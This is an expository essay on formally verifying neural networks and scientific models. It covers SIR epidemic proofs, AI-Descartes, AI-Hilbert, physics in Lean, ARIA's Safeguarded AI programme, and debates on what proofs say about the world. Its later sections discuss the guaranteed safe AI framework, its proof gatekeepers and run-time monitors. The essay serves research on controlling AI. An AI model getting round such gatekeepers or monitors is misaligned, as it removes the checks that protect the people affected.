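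Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism and generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than brute force, but more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Proofs can therefore test mechanistic explanations without relying on how convincing they sound. If researchers misdescribe the network, the proof built on their description will either fail or guarantee very little. Méloux and colleagues found that explanations of networks with random weights can look plausible, but these explanations should do badly on such a test because the networks have no accuracy to guarantee.

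Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the test to networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. They turned two explanations that other researchers had published of how such networks work into proofs, but got no useful bound on accuracy. A proof based on their own, more complete explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, in a third of the time that brute force takes. Also that year, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers on a clock face. They found that one layer approximates an integral by adding up many small pieces, and used this to bound the layer's output without checking every input.

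All these networks are tiny and solve problems with known answers. The main obstacle to going further is noise, the many small deviations of a trained network from the tidy mechanism that researchers describe. Suppose there are 100 deviations, each at most 0.01 in size. If they are independent, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. After several layers, the guarantee can become worthless even though the explanation is nearly right. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, has proposed assuming that such errors are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise. That would give much tighter estimates for large networks, but they would no longer be proofs because they rest on this assumption.

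### Properties that nobody can specify

Faster computers and better bounds will not help prove a property that nobody can define mathematically. Proving that a network recognises tumours, for example, would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a tumour. Anyone who had that definition could diagnose tumours with it and would hardly need the network.

Verification of image classifiers therefore usually concerns robustness. An engineer proves that no small change to the pixels of a particular labelled image alters its classification. The classification itself may still be wrong. If the network misses a tumour in the original image, the proof shows that it also misses the tumour in every slightly altered version. The proof also does not cover images of other patients, or of the same patient lying at a slightly different angle, because a change of angle alters many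 pixels by a large amount.

Some researchers use another network to define the property. In one of the competition's tests, a generator network produces pictures of a car from only five inputs. One sets the car's distance and the other four set the conditions. The verifier must prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly in every picture the generator can produce from inputs in a given range. This is much closer to what an engineer wants to know, but the generator is also a black box, and the proof covers real photographs only to the extent that they resemble the generator's pictures.

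Text raises a similar problem. In another test, researchers wanted to prove that a filter recognises a question such as "Are you a robot?" however it is phrased. They produced many variants of each sentence, converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier has to prove that the filter gives the right answer for every point in the box. However, a new phrasing may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

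Scientific models are better suited to formal proof, because scientists can state some of what they know exactly. They may know that a concentration cannot be negative, that mass is conserved, or that a machine part's remaining life never increases as it wears. One of the competition's tests checks this last kind of property for networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. A newer version of the competition's specification language can refer to two runs of the same network, which makes it easier to state that a larger input never gives a smaller output.

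These properties rule out particular mistakes, but a bad model can satisfy all of them. If a network predicted 4 tonnes of wheat for every field, its predictions would stay between 0 and 10 tonnes and would never fall with more rain. Only a comparison with real harvests would show that the network is useless.

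## Can a scientific model be checked by machine?

A machine can find some mistakes in equations and simulation programs without any measurements. Someone may add days to metres, lose people or energy between two formulas, or write code that solves the wrong equation. A machine can also check whether two linked models agree and whether a formula follows from accepted theory. These checks matter more now that AI agents write models faster than people can read them.

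### An epidemic model

A standard epidemic model divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered and are immune. The three numbers change at the rates

S′ = −βSI/N

I′ = βSI/N − γI

R′ = γI.

Each infected person has enough contact with β people a day to infect them, but only the fraction S/N of those are still susceptible. Infected people recover at a rate of γ per day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. At the start, when almost everyone is susceptible, each case infects β/γ others.

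Checking units already catches some mistakes. If infections last five days, γ in the equation R′ = γI should be 0.2 per day. If someone enters the duration of 5 days instead, γI is in person-days while R′ is in people per day, and a unit checker rejects the equation. *Lean4Physics* (2025) provides a system of units in the proof checker Lean, with seven base units, including time, length and mass, and rules for calculating with them. But a unit checker would not catch a wrong value in the right unit, such as γ = 0.5 per day.

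To prove that the model never creates or loses people, add the three equations:

S′ + I′ + R′ = −βSI/N + βSI/N − γI + γI = 0.

The total therefore stays at N. The proof works for any values of β and γ, so it holds whether each case infects two people or three.

The two epidemics are very different, though. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −(β/γ)S/N, which means that S shrinks exponentially as R grows. If the epidemic starts with very few cases and z is the share of the population infected by the end, then

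1 − z = e^(−(β/γ)z).

The solution is about 80 per cent if each case infects two people and about 94 per cent if each infects three, a difference of about 144,000 infections in a city of a million. A proof checker can verify this formula as well, but an epidemiologist needs data from real outbreaks to choose the value of β/γ.

The conservation proof also doesn't show that the model has the right structure for any real epidemic, only that it is consistent with a fixed population. If immunity wears off, people move from R back to S. The total is still N, but the disease may now persist indefinitely.

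### Code and linked models

A program usually solves these equations in small time steps. The simplest method multiplies each rate by the length of the step, h, and adds the result to the current number. This keeps the total population at exactly N, for the same reason as before. But with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2 per day, five-day steps and 1 per cent of people infected at the start, the calculated susceptible share of the population at day 25 is minus 7 per cent.

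The equations never give a negative number of people, so the fault comes from the time step. The program's next value of S is S(1 − hβI/N). If I is between 0 and N and hβ is at most 1, this cannot be negative. Here, that limits steps to at most 1⅔ days. The same limit keeps I from going negative, so a proof checker can confirm by induction that all three numbers stay between 0 and N at every step. Showing that the results are accurate requires another proof that bounds their distance from the exact solution.

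Even then, the proof may concern an idealised program. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, point out that a guarantee about an algorithm applies to the actual code only if it accounts for numerical errors and implementation details. *LeanBET* (2026) narrows this gap for a calculation that chemists use to estimate a material's surface area from the amount of gas that sticks to it. Because Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, the derivation, the running code and the proofs can be kept together.

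Linking two models can produce wrong results even if each is correct on its own. Suppose an epidemic model passes its daily infections to a hospital model designed to take daily reported cases. Both numbers are in people per day, so a unit checker won't flag an error. If doctors report only one infection in three, the hospital model will overestimate the number of beds needed by a factor of three. A machine can catch this mistake only if the teams that built the models have stated what their numbers mean in a form it can compare.

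### AI-Descartes

Symbolic regression often produces several formulas that fit the data about equally well. In *AI Descartes*, Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021; journal version 2023) proposed choosing between them by checking which one follows from known theory. Scientists give the system measurements and a list of axioms. Symbolic regression proposes formulas, and a theorem prover tries to derive each one from the axioms. If the prover succeeds, the system returns the proof. The system can also show that a formula does not follow, by finding values that satisfy the axioms but not the formula.

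Fitted constants are rarely exact, so the system also calculates a "reasoning error", which measures how far a formula's predictions are from those the axioms imply. It can do this for values nobody has measured.

For Kepler's third law, the axioms included Newton's law of gravity and the balance of forces in an orbit. None of the proposed formulas followed exactly from them, but some came close. For pairs of stars that orbit each other, the best was

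p = √( d³ / (0.9967m₁ + m₂) ),

where p is the orbital period, d is the distance between the stars, and m₁ and m₂ are their masses, all in suitable units. Newton's theory gives 1 instead of 0.9967. Two other candidates fitted the measurements better, but this was the only one of the three that depended correctly on both masses and the distance.

The system did prove a formula for how much gas sticks to a surface at a given pressure. Irving Langmuir's theory determines the form of this formula but not its constants, which vary with the material. The researchers therefore had the prover show only that suitable constants exist. It succeeded for one formula on each of two datasets, but it ran out of time on 9 of the 14 formulas they tried. Two of those have the form of a known extension of Langmuir's theory, so failure to prove a formula is weak evidence against it.

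The system found a simpler formula than Einstein's for how much a moving clock slows down. It is proportional to the square of the speed and stays within 2 per cent of Einstein's up to about a third of the speed of light. Cornelio and colleagues then replaced the axiom that light always has the same speed with the Newtonian assumption that light from a moving source travels faster. The prover confirmed that the new axioms were consistent with each other, although one was false. The error showed up in the comparison with data, because the new axioms imply that moving clocks do not slow down at all, and none of the formulas that fitted the atomic-clock data was compatible with them.

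### AI-Hilbert

AI-Hilbert uses data and theory at the same time, whereas AI-Descartes uses theory only after it has found formulas in the data. In *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023) require the axioms and the law to be polynomials, which contain only sums and products of variables. The program searches for a law that fits the data and is a combination of the axioms. It returns the law and the multipliers used in the combination, which serve as a certificate.

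A simplified version of Kepler's law shows how this works. A light planet of mass m moves in a circle of radius r around a star of mass M. F is the force on the planet, G is the gravitational constant, w is the planet's angular speed, and p is its period divided by 2π. Each axiom is an expression that equals zero:

A = Fr² − GMm (Newton's law of gravity)

B = F − mrw² (the force needed for circular motion)

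C = wp − 1 (the link between speed and period).

Now multiply them by p², −r²p² and −mr³(wp + 1) and add the results:

p²A − r²p²B − mr³(wp + 1)C = mr³ − GMmp².

A, B and C are all zero, so the left side is zero and r³ = GMp², which is Kepler's law. Anyone can check the multipliers by multiplying out the brackets. When some axioms are inequalities, the certificate also uses sums of squares, which are never negative.

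AI-Hilbert derived Einstein's formula for moving clocks and the full law, in which both bodies move. From theory alone, it derived the speed of a fluid flowing smoothly through a pipe and the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves. The gravitational-wave problem had more than 416,000 candidate terms. The computer took four hours to set it up and less than seven seconds to solve it.

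The program also proved a Bell inequality, a limit on how measurements can be correlated if every particle has definite properties before anyone measures them. Let A, B and C be three such properties, each equal to 1 or −1. At least two of them must be equal, so

P(A = B) + P(A = C) + P(B = C) ≥ 1.

The proof is correct, yet quantum experiments violate the inequality. At least one of the assumptions behind it must therefore be false of nature.

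### Wrong and missing axioms

Axioms that contradict each other cause a different problem, because anything follows from them. If one axiom is x = 0 and another is x = 1, subtracting the first from the second gives 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by any expression q then gives q = 0, so every possible law has a valid certificate.

AI-Hilbert deals with this by limiting the number of axioms it may use and choosing the combination whose law fits the data best. In a test on moving clocks, Cory-Wright and colleagues gave it five correct axioms and the false Newtonian one. They let it use at most five and specified which two could not both be true. It dropped the Newtonian axiom and found Einstein's formula in about six seconds. For Kepler's law, they added a wrong formula that AI-Descartes had produced for planets around other stars. That formula ignores the mass of the lighter body. Given a few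 observations of double stars, AI-Hilbert discarded this formula and found the right law.

In both tests, the researchers knew that exactly one axiom was wrong and set the limit accordingly. A working scientist usually does not know how many axioms are wrong. If a false axiom contradicts nothing else, the scientist can notice the error only if the resulting law fits the data poorly.

Axioms can also make up for scarce data. On simulated measurements without noise, AI-Hilbert needed 71 data points to find Kepler's law without any axioms, 46 when only the axiom about the centre of mass was missing, and none with all the axioms. However, many theories use derivatives, integrals or other functions that polynomials cannot easily express, such as the exponential in the formula for the final size of an epidemic.

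### Physics and chemistry in Lean

AI systems now propose far more hypotheses than scientists can verify, according to Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. They find that most methods for adding scientific knowledge to machine learning give no guarantee that the result obeys it. For instance, developers often train a physics-informed network to minimise

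λ₁ × (error on the data) + λ₂ × (violation of the equation) + λ₃ × (violation of the boundary conditions).

Such a network may break the equation slightly if that improves its fit to the data. Developers can also build a law such as energy conservation into the network's structure, so that the network always obeys it. But this usually works only for laws about observable quantities, whereas AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert can also use axioms about unmeasured forces.

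In their review, Cornelio and colleagues doubt that Lean can do for natural science what it has done for mathematics. Scientists have no agreed set of axioms, since quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. People or programs can also make mistakes when they translate a scientific problem into formal language.

Krippendorf and colleagues think science can do without common axioms. Physicists can start from the equations of a particular calculation and prove what follows from them, as the conservation proof does for the epidemic. This seems right, provided nobody combines results whose starting assumptions conflict. Physicists therefore write each physical assumption as a condition of the theorem that uses it. Lean also lets them declare an assumption true everywhere, but two such declarations could contradict each other and undermine every later proof.

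Translation is harder to check. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended and whether its assumptions suit the real system. Krippendorf and colleagues warn about theorems that sound like physical results but only repeat a definition. In the epidemic model, an agent could define R as N − S − I instead of calculating recoveries. It could then prove that the population is constant, and the proof would work even if the equations for S and I were wrong.

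One safeguard is to prove many simple facts that should hold if the definitions are right. For example, if β is zero, nobody new should become infected, and if β is less than γ, the number of infected people should never rise. AI is good at producing such tests. It is also much better at proving theorems than at choosing definitions, so Krippendorf and colleagues want experts to concentrate on the definitions.

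Early work covered standard theory. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) derived Langmuir's formula and results in thermodynamics and mechanics from stated premises. *HepLean* (2024) began a library of high-energy physics in Lean, and *Digitalizing Wick's theorem* (2025) added that theorem, which physicists use to calculate how particles interact. The library's contributors renamed it PhysLean and have since merged it with one on quantum information to form Physlib.

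This work exposed a serious mistake in published physics. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add a widely cited 2006 paper to Physlib. That paper concerns an extension of the standard theory of particles with a second set of Higgs fields. The extended theory is stable only if the fields' potential energy has a lower limit. The 2006 paper gave a condition that was supposed to hold exactly when the theory is stable. Tooby-Smith found a potential that meets the condition but has no lower limit, and verified this counterexample in Lean.

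A stable theory needs a potential with one lower limit that holds for every ratio between the fields. For a given ratio, the potential has the form aK + bK², where K measures the overall strength of the fields and a and b depend on the ratio. If a is negative and b is positive, the lowest value is −a²/(4b). This value is finite for each ratio, but it may fall without limit as the ratio changes.

Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work, because it arises only on the boundary between stable and unstable theories and many physicists use a simpler test. He chose the paper because it was mathematical and likely to be correct, and it was among the first research papers in physics that anyone had tried to formalise. He worries that many other papers contain such errors. One case is not enough to estimate how many, but it shows that a false theorem can survive for 20 years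 in a field whose members are good at mathematics.

Tooby-Smith wrote and checked the formal version with little use of AI. AI has since made larger projects practical. Michael Douglas and colleagues used Claude Code and other assistants to formalise the construction of the simplest quantum field theory, in which particles do not interact, and prove that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. The physicists chose the definitions and the mathematical strategy.

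### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is trying to make this kind of modelling and proof much cheaper. In its 2024 plans, ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which would require proof that the AI's actions were safe. This was a version of an approach called guaranteed safe AI.

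In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools. It did so shortly before the deadline and spent more on the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the director at the time, said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought he would probably have selected none of the teams applying.

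ARIA's programme later made cybersecurity its main application and dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, such as energy grids. Existing projects on physical systems will continue to their scheduled end, according to ARIA's programme page. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple and published a new thesis in May 2026. By then, Ammann considered timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient.

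Scientists now write models as differential equations, random processes, networks of events and many other forms, which are hard to combine. The new thesis proposes a common modelling language with a shared foundation that could express all of them. Ammann compares this foundation to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed for databases in 1970, which became the basis for the query language SQL. The foundation would come from category theory, a branch of mathematics that can treat all of these models as diagrams of connected parts.

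A Petri net, a type of diagram for events, illustrates how a machine could check a scientific model. It can describe an epidemic using two kinds of event. In one, a susceptible person and an infected person become two infected people. In the other, an infected person becomes a recovered person. Neither event changes the number of people, so the population stays constant. Software can turn the same diagram into differential equations for a large city or a simulation of random infections in a village, and the proof that the population stays constant applies to both.

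ARIA also plans a database that stores models together with their proofs. If one agent added births to the epidemic model while another relied on a constant population, the database would flag the conflict when they tried to merge their work. The common language would also handle uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. For example, an epidemiologist might know only that each case infects between two and three people. A machine could then prove that, in this model, between about 80 and 94 per cent of the population will be infected. This result is more useful than the conservation proof, but it still depends on the model's other assumptions.

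Ammann writes that for models of epidemics, the climate, ecosystems and the economy, the programme may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". Programmers can often specify exactly what correct software must do, but nobody can write such a specification for an epidemic, because the correct answer depends on what happens in the world. A machine can still check whether the units match, whether people disappear from the model and whether linked models use the same assumptions. These checks are worthwhile, but an opaque model could pass some of them, so they alone would not end scientists' reliance on black boxes.

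The strongest evidence for ARIA's approach comes from software. In an earlier American military programme, testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The formally verified components, which included the core of an operating system, withstood the attacks. ARIA is now giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI can produce formal proofs for widely used software and hardware.

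Its applied modelling work is at an earlier stage. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is testing applications with companies. Dei Vilkinsons, its chief executive, wrote in May 2026 that HASH hopes to extend its platform to provide "probabilistic proofs of safety". Neither Ammann's thesis nor ARIA's programme page reports a verified model of an epidemic, the climate or an ecosystem. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has not yet decided whether to invite another round of applications before then.

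## What does a proof about a model say about the real world?

Every proof depends on assumptions. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from them, but not that they are true of a city, a river or the computer that runs a program. Computer scientists and earth scientists were arguing about this limit decades before anyone proposed using proofs to control AI.

### Programs and physical machines

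In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that people could in principle deduce everything a program would do, in a given environment, from its text alone. The philosopher James Fetzer rejected this idea in *Program verification* (1988) by distinguishing algorithms from programs. Fetzer argued that mathematicians can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract procedure, but only a program can run, and it does so as part of a physical machine whose behavior nobody can know by deduction alone. He concluded that a completely reliable proof of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

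Fetzer's article drew furious letters. The computer scientists Bevier, Smith and Young replied that the difference between a physical logic gate and the mathematical function it carries out is too small to matter. They added that if people could learn nothing about a physical gate from a mathematical model, physics would be impossible too. *Program and Code* disputes Fetzer's starting point, arguing that the electrons in a computer's memory only represent a program, much as ink on paper represents a formula. On this view, the program itself is a proper subject for proof, but an engineer still wants to know what the electrons will do.

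The logician Jon Barwise took a middle position in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He agreed with Fetzer that a proof applies to a model of the computer, but pointed out that all applied mathematics works this way. A theorem about a model is informative about the real thing to the extent that the two match, and people usually learn that extent from experience. Computers are a favourable case because people design them and understand them well.

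Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection refutes only the view that a proof makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, a formally verified operating-system core, still test things such as the code that the proof assumes is correct, the system's speed, and whether its functions do what users expect. Researchers who searched for bugs in CompCert, a verified program that translates code into machine instructions, found them in its unverified parts.

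Fetzer was therefore right about the logic, but he gave no reason to expect verified programs to fail often. Barwise saw a bigger problem outside the computer. A program can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause an accident because they did not foresee some situation or user. He thought modelling a computer, or even the solar system, was easy compared with modelling the program's users.

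### Models of open systems

Chip makers design hardware to behave like a mathematical model and discard the chips that don't, but scientists who study groundwater have to take the ground as it is. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning establish that it is true. Verification is possible only in a closed system, such as a proof in logic, where the premises include everything relevant. Natural systems are open. Scientists never have all the measurements, and an assumption that worked at one site may fail at the next. One of the paper's main examples was the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, because government agencies wanted "validated" models to show that it would be safe.

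Like the model that used the wrong gene to predict drug resistance, a groundwater model can fit all the available data and still be wrong. Suppose rain seeps into the strip of land between two parallel streams at a rate R, and K measures how easily water flows through the ground. If the streams are a distance L apart and both have water level h₀, standard theory gives the height h of the water table at a distance x from one of them:

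h² = h₀² + (R/K) x (L − x).

A proof checker could confirm that this formula for the water level, h, follows from the theory. But h depends only on the ratio of the recharge rate, R, to the hydraulic conductivity, K. If a modeller doubles both, the predicted water levels stay the same but the predicted flow is twice as fast, so waste leaking into the ground would reach a stream in half the time. The modeller cannot tell which values are right from measurements of water levels alone.

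Oreskes and colleagues also warn that two wrong assumptions may cancel out. They argue that a good fit does not prove a model, just as finding someone at home does not prove that it is raining, even if that person promised to stay at home when it rains. Successful predictions only make a model more probable, especially if they come from varied circumstances. The paper cites a review of five groundwater models whose forecasts researchers later checked. None of the models had predicted accurately.

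The logical part of this argument applies to every claim about the world, including an engineer's claim that a bridge will stand, so it cannot show that groundwater models are less trustworthy than bridge calculations. The failed forecasts are a better reason for caution because they can show this. Oreskes and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models are mainly useful for guiding research. The atmosphere is also an open system, yet forecasters have checked so many weather forecasts that people can sensibly plan around them.

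Part of the dispute is about what "validated" means. Rykiel (1996), reviewing the literature for ecologists, found that some authors thought scientists could validate models, some thought they could only refute them, and others thought validation was impossible. SCEC's *Inference Spiral of System Science*, a set of slides from an earthquake research centre in California, defines a validated model as one that is credible enough for forecasting, not necessarily one that is true. This definition avoids the logical objection, but scientists still have to show that a model is credible for the forecast in question, which is much harder for buried waste over ten thousand years than for tomorrow's rain.

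### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a way to prove that powerful AI systems are safe. ARIA's original plan for a gatekeeper was a version of it. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory has since cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

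The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

Suppose a neural network sets the gates of a dam once an hour, and the specification is that the water must never rise above 10 metres. According to the world model, inflow raises the water by at most 0.3 metres an hour. A verifier proves that the network releases at least 0.3 metres an hour whenever the level is 9 metres or more. If the level is below 9 metres at the start of an hour, it therefore cannot pass 9.3 metres in that hour. If it starts between 9 and 9.3 metres, at least as much water leaves as enters, so the level does not rise. So if the water starts below 9.3 metres, it never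 rises above that level.

This proof does not require anyone to know why the network chooses a particular setting. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the AI may stay uninterpretable, but they want people to be able to understand the world model, because the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. For the dam, a hydrologist has to judge whether 0.3 metres an hour is the most that can flow in, and a regulator or a resident downstream can challenge that number.

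This helps if the river is easier to understand than the network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They admit it is an open question in each field whether a readable world model is easier to build than a readable AI. The world model is probably easier for a dam, but perhaps not for a medical AI, which would need a model of the human body.

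### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The examples for the dam are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example for the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the AI's training | A network trained on past floods |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A second network that predicts the water level |
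| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models written by scientists | A system that weighs thousands of possible models of the river |
| 3 | One or more causal models that experts have fully audited | A water-flow model that hydrologists have checked line by line |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics | Flow equations with proved limits on their error |
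| 5 | None, because the specification holds in all possible worlds | A rule that the network never orders a gate to open beyond its limit |

At level 1, a proof would show only that one black box behaves well according to another. A verifier could complete the proof, but nobody could say which assumptions about the river it relied on.

Level 3 is the first that requires people to examine the whole model. The model could be a program written by a language model, much as AI agents already write scientific simulations. Dalrymple and colleagues would place such a program at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Length is another, because experts cannot fully audit half a million lines of code in a reasonable time.

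Level 4 would take an immense amount of computing. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to decide whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on what human cells contain, which scientists have to measure.

Level 5 provides the most certainty but covers the fewest questions. The rule about the gate's limit concerns only the network's output, so it holds in any weather, but it doesn't establish whether the dam will overflow. Most properties that engineers have proved about neural networks are of this kind. Fetzer's objection applies even here, since the computer might not run the network correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

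Engineers can model parts of one system with different levels of rigor. They might have a very rigorous model of a water gauge and a much less rigorous one of how people use the water.

### The probability that the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose that at each step, if the model has been right so far, it is wrong with probability at most ε. The probability that it stays right for n steps is then at least

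(1 − ε)ⁿ,

so the proved property holds in the real world with at least that probability.

For 1,000 steps, the formula gives only about 37 per cent when ε is 0.001, but 99.9 per cent when ε is one in a million. If each step is an hour, that covers about six weeks. Over a year, the figures are almost zero and 99.1 per cent. A model that seems accurate from one hour to the next can therefore be far too inaccurate for a long guarantee. These figures are minimums, because many errors do no harm. For example, if the inflow briefly reaches 0.35 metres an hour when the reservoir is half empty, the model is wrong but the water stays well below 10 metres.

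It is hard to show that ε is small enough. A run of 300 correct predictions suggests an error rate below 1 per cent, but it takes about 3 million correct hourly predictions to suggest a rate below one in a million. That would require more than 340 years of river records, and the climate would have to stay the same throughout.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is somewhat optimistic, because a convincing test of that rate would take about three million miles without help. They add that the result may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive.

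Engineers can show that a failure rate is very low without centuries of records by combining safeguards. Suppose the inflow exceeds the model's limit in 1 hour out of 1,000, and an emergency spillway fails on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions. Both happen together in one hour in a million, and engineers can test each rate with a few thousand trials. But the two events must be independent. The storm that causes the flood might also cut off power to the spillway, so testing the spillway in good weather could make it look more reliable than it is.

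Engineers could also make the world model more cautious. If they assume an inflow of up to 0.5 metres an hour instead of 0.3, the model will be wrong less often, but the dam will need gates that can release more water.

### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model is close enough to reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

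The talk also describes gaps between the property people want, the specification, the program and reality. The first gap can be serious. In the dam example, people want to avoid a flood, but the specification covers only the water level behind the dam. A network could satisfy it by suddenly releasing enough water to flood the town below, and the proof would still be correct.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that verification tools cannot handle even a small language model with a few billion parameters. The framework can avoid this problem by having a verifier check an AI's outputs instead of its weights. For example, the AI could propose a daily plan for the dam's gates, which would take effect only if it came with a proof.

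In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) compares the framework's ambitions with what engineers have proved so far. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the lander's software. The proofs did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the risk of failure from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent. Despite enormous investment in self-driving cars, no manufacturer can prove that its cars will not crash.

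Dickson thinks that the most serious threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, scientists would have to simulate the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell. Scientists also lack the data for a simulation of the whole body. Google and its partners took years to map one millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but doubts that it will soon help enough with models and specifications. As the work on physics in Lean showed, AI is still weaker at choosing definitions than at proving theorems.

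*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the framework's authors, replies to both critics. It mainly argues that a world model can be correct without being exact. Such a model, called a sound over-approximation, has to include everything the real system might do, but it may also include things that never happen. For example, the claim that a machine stays below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict its temperature. The limit of 0.3 metres an hour is the same type of claim, and the dam's engineers do not need to simulate every raindrop to make it.

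The response applies the same idea to viruses. Scientists could check each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and would need to model only a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. The test is deliberately too strict, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a good answer to the claim that scientists would have to simulate a whole body, but it does not yet provide a reliable test. A newly designed virus might well have proteins unlike those in the training data, and models such as AlphaFold 3 do worse on such proteins. A DNA sequence could also be dangerous without belonging to a virus, for instance if it contains the instructions for a toxin.

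Dickson also raises the more practical problem of how a buyer with a valid proof can know that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes. The machine may have a faulty part or a hidden back door, and users of an internet chatbot cannot inspect the machine at all. The response suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, but adds that people would then also need to know that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

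One objection is that the framework only moves the problem. The response is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down. For the dam, moving the problem is progress, because a hydrologist can investigate one limit on the inflow far more easily than a network's weights. Setting that limit would still require threat modelling, in which the hydrologist asks what could push the inflow above it, such as a landslide or the collapse of another dam upstream.

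The response also narrows the claim. It recommends the framework for scientifically well-understood problems where chaotic behaviour does not dominate, such as managing power grids or supply chains, and says it probably won't produce safe chatbots. The original paper's more ambitious examples include household robots that never harm anyone and an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate, with proof that they would work. Dickson's criticism is strong against those examples but much weaker against managing power grids.

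### Human behaviour as a set of possibilities

Many world models have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, because a program that could predict people so well would itself be a very powerful AI. They accept that such cases may involve a fundamental trade-off between readability and accuracy.

Their solution is to give up precise prediction. The world model describes a set of things people might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to prove that the system is safe for all of them. The epidemic model in which each case infects between two and three people works similarly. Such a model is easy to read, and it is correct as long as what people actually do is in the set.

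A larger set makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it also makes the proof harder. Suppose the dam also supplies a town, and a second specification requires at least 2 metres of water. The town's use may lower the water by up to 0.01 metres an hour. If the water starts at 5 metres and no rain falls, the town could bring it down to 2 metres in 300 hours, or 12.5 days, even with the gates closed, so no controller can guarantee that minimum for a month. The engineers would have to add an assumption that some rain will fall or that the town will ration its water.

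People may also react to what the AI does. If residents hear that the network has started to save water, they might fill their bathtubs, and consumption could exceed anything in the records. The engineers need to allow for such reactions when they choose the set. This is easier for a whole town than for one person because individual differences tend to average out, but a rumour can make everyone act the same way at once.

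### Checking the world model at run time

Because any world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues want engineers to keep checking it while the AI is in use. A monitor compares measurements with what the model allows. If they disagree, a simpler and more cautious backup system takes over, because just switching the AI off could be dangerous, for example in a car on a motorway.

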